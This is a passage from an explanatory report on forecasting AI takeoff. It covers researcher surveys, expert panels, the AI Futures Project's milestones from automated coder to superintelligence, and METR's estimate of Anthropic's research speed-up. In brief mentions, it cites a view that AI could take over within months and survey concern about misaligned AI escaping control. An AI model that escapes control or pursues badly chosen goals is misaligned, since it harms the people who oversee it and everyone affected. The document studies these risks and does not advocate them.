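| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability. That explanation doesn't fit the question well, because the question is about when occupations could be automated, not when they will be. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts itself isn't sure why the gap is so large. People may think of surgeons and priests when asked about "every occupation" and of tests when asked about "every task".

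Treating 2042 as the start of takeoff and 2098 as the end would imply a takeoff of 56 years, but the two dates are for almost the same event, described in different ways. The 56-year gap is larger than any change between editions of the survey. Between 2016 and 2024, researchers' date for "every task" moved from 2061 to 2042, a change of 19 years, or about a third of the gap.

### Who replies

A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the previous edition of the survey. Katja Grace, who runs the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust its method is because of misunderstandings. In 2023, most of the groups of researchers that AI Impacts compared replied at similar rates, which is reassuring but can't show what those who didn't reply think.

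In the latest edition, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. For every 100 researchers invited, about ten replied and about five gave that answer. Without assumptions about the other 90, the number who would give it could be anywhere from five to 95. It is probably not near either extreme, but the survey alone can't rule them out.

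*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended an event on AI existential risk at Harvard University. Their median answer to an adapted version of AI Impacts' question was about 50 per cent before the event, compared with 5 per cent among researchers in 2023. Small changes in wording and two years of AI progress between the surveys could explain some of the difference, but people who choose to attend such an event are likely to be more worried already.

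Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in AI Impacts' sample, because those companies now publish less. These researchers may know more than others about how far AI research has sped up. They also have a financial and reputational stake in the answer, so including more of them would introduce another bias.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a smaller survey, in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers directly about self-improvement in October 2026. About 26 per cent thought AI could already improve itself recursively, and another 21 per cent expected this within two years. Only 22 per cent thought AGI already existed, so a few respondents may believe that the feedback loop has started before general ability has arrived, as in Cunningham and colleagues' model. But the difference is about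 four people, and some respondents may have counted any AI that helps to write the next model's code as self-improving.

Interviews allow more careful questions but reach even fewer people. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes two earlier interview studies of automated AI research, one with eight researchers and one with five.

### A forecast about other forecasters

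The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

In April and May 2026, the median expert on the panel gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Because these years are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, someone who holds both of the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 per cent (50 per cent of 80 per cent), not 50 per cent.

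Genewein and colleagues put AGI at the level of the median person. A system that met the institute's standard would already be well above that level, so a takeoff measured from the institute's AGI would be shorter than one measured from theirs.

The institute has itself misreported an answer because of how the question was worded. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that presented the panel, the institute corrected a result after criticism from the blogger titotal and others. The experts had predicted that 23 per cent of panellists would say in 2030 that the world most closely resembled a scenario of "rapid" progress, but the institute had presented this as a 23 per cent chance of the scenario. Someone could be sure that progress will be slow and still expect 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid.

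### A ladder from coding to everything

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, breaks takeoff into steps. It became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and its later updates, the main milestones are these:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Breadth |
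|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | One kind of work |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | One field |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks | General |
| Superintelligence | Far outperform the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | General |

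The first two milestones are narrow abilities, although the systems that reach them may not be narrow. The group's model estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would need and when companies will have it. It then simulates how much AI would speed up AI research once the automated coder exists.

The group initially used METR's time horizons to set the first step. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had come to think that horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half, and that an automated coder would need an 80 per cent horizon of one year of human work instead of three.

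Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80 per cent horizon of about 70 minutes. A working year of 2,000 hours is about 10.7 doublings longer. The date the horizon reaches that length depends on whether later doublings take as long as earlier ones. These figures are illustrative, and the first doubling takes four months in each row.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 10.7 doublings | Automated coder |
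|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 27 months | Spring 2028 |
| The same | 43 months | Autumn 2029 |
| 10% longer | 71 months | Early 2032 |

Kokotajlo's date of mid-2028 is close to the top row, so it presumably relies on some acceleration. A 10 per cent change in either direction would be hard to see in a few years of noisy data, but it moves the date by more than a year in one direction and more than two years in the other. A reader commenting on titotal's critique of the timeline models behind *AI 2027* singled out the setting for how much easier or harder progress gets.

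By August the group was making a similar criticism of its own method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people disagree strongly about how much the trend should bend upwards, and so make vastly different predictions. They also admitted it's unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Because a speed-up of 1 means no help, they subtract 1 and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. For example, if programmers worked twice as fast today and an automated coder corresponded to a 17-fold speed-up, the remainder would have to grow from 1 to 16. That would take four doublings, or two years if it doubled every six months. But this method also needs a threshold that nobody has observed, and the figure for the current speed-up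 comes partly from programmers' own estimates.

### One report, many forecasts

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 changed the group's forecasts much more than either of those updates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from it that AI progress at Anthropic is about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

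They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This implies that general ability would soon follow narrow ability. Suppose a forecaster gives the superhuman researcher a 70 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and the general system a 50 per cent chance. Because the general system can also do AI research, it arrives by then in five out of seven cases where the researcher does. If Cunningham and colleagues are right that broad ability could lag far behind, the forecast for the researcher could be correct while the forecast for the general system was years too early.

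The group tried several methods of dating the superhuman researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's help to research per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
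| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Several are based on Anthropic's own figures or on METR's reading of them, and METR's report influenced the group most. METR guesses that about 80 per cent of the speed-up is due to AI, so at the low end of its range, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

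The earliest date in the table, February, is also the least reliable, because it comes from the few runs of Kokotajlo's version of the model that happened to match METR's report. Before that report, his version gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. If METR is right, this counts heavily against the model. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May, the date moved later. They looked for the reason the model had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

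Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He thinks some people are overreacting, and that they should have made much of their change of mind months earlier, based on what the companies had already said. He reports that Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mother Jones describes the most alarmed forecasters as a small community, and says even they usually think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

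Naam objects to the whole approach. He says these forecasts imply that by 2027 AI will do tasks that take people years, far longer than the tasks it manages in companies' own research. The forecasters have partly answered this by moving away from time horizons, but they still have to turn scores and staff estimates into a date when AI will replace researchers.

Different definitions can't explain the gap between the group's 2027 and the panel's 2050. Outperforming top experts at virtually all tasks is at least roughly as demanding a standard as the institute's definition of AGI, yet Lifland and colleagues think AI could meet it more than twenty years before the panel's date. The panel answered before METR's report came out, so some of its members may have changed their minds since.

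### How earlier forecasts turned out

Over the past 18 months, forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' predictions with what happened over that period. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd himself. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the advances they promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have done quite well.

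The Forecasting Research Institute similarly wrote in another 2026 report that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. But experts could be less wrong about jobs than about benchmark scores.

*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the measurable parts of the scenario were coming true at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They calculated that, at that rate, the takeoff it describes would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75 per cent as more data came in. The choice of average affects this estimate too. Counting each prediction separately, instead of grouping them by type, had already given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent.

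The group has also moved its published dates both earlier and later. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model did, largely because the group expected less help from AI before that point. Eleven months later, METR reported more help than the new model had assumed.

None of these scores measures the accuracy of takeoff forecasts. Someone can be right about how fast AI improves while people do most of the research and still be wrong about what happens when AI does it. Müller and Bostrom noted that predictions of human-level AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made. There is no similar record for the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, because AI has not yet reached human level by any definition that most researchers accept.

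### Which catastrophe researchers fear

No published survey seems to ask experts directly whether they fear catastrophe more from people misusing AI in particular fields or from general systems that escape control. AI Impacts came fairly close when it asked researchers how concerned they were about various scenarios over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that 83 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned about false information, and around 70 per cent about dangerous groups using AI to make things like engineered viruses. Only 46 per cent were that concerned about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

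Concern about a risk depends on both how likely it is and how bad it would be. Suppose a researcher gives engineered viruses a 2 per cent chance of killing ten million people, and a misaligned AI a 0.5 per cent chance of killing all eight billion. The expected number of deaths is 200,000 from the viruses and 40 million from the AI, but the researcher might well be more concerned about the viruses because that catastrophe is four times as likely.

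People also answer differently when a survey doesn't give them a list to choose from. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. This is compatible with AI Impacts' result, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and still think first of deepfakes or unemployment.

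*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate the probability and severity of 24 risks separately. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts thought 18 of the 24 risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if things continued as usual. With practical safeguards in place, they thought five still did: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyber attacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

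The study counts either a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars as catastrophic, so a cyber attack that killed nobody could qualify. MIT Sloan explains that the risk from advanced AI capabilities covers harm from both misuse and misalignment. An expert who feared a terrorist with a virology model and one who feared a rogue superintelligence could therefore have given that risk the same high rating.

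A survey could separate the two risks by asking each expert to divide their total estimate of AI catastrophe between misuse in a particular field and loss of control of a general system. It would need to ask separately about a million deaths and about extinction, because the same expert might reasonably attribute most of the first risk to misuse and most of the second to loss of control.
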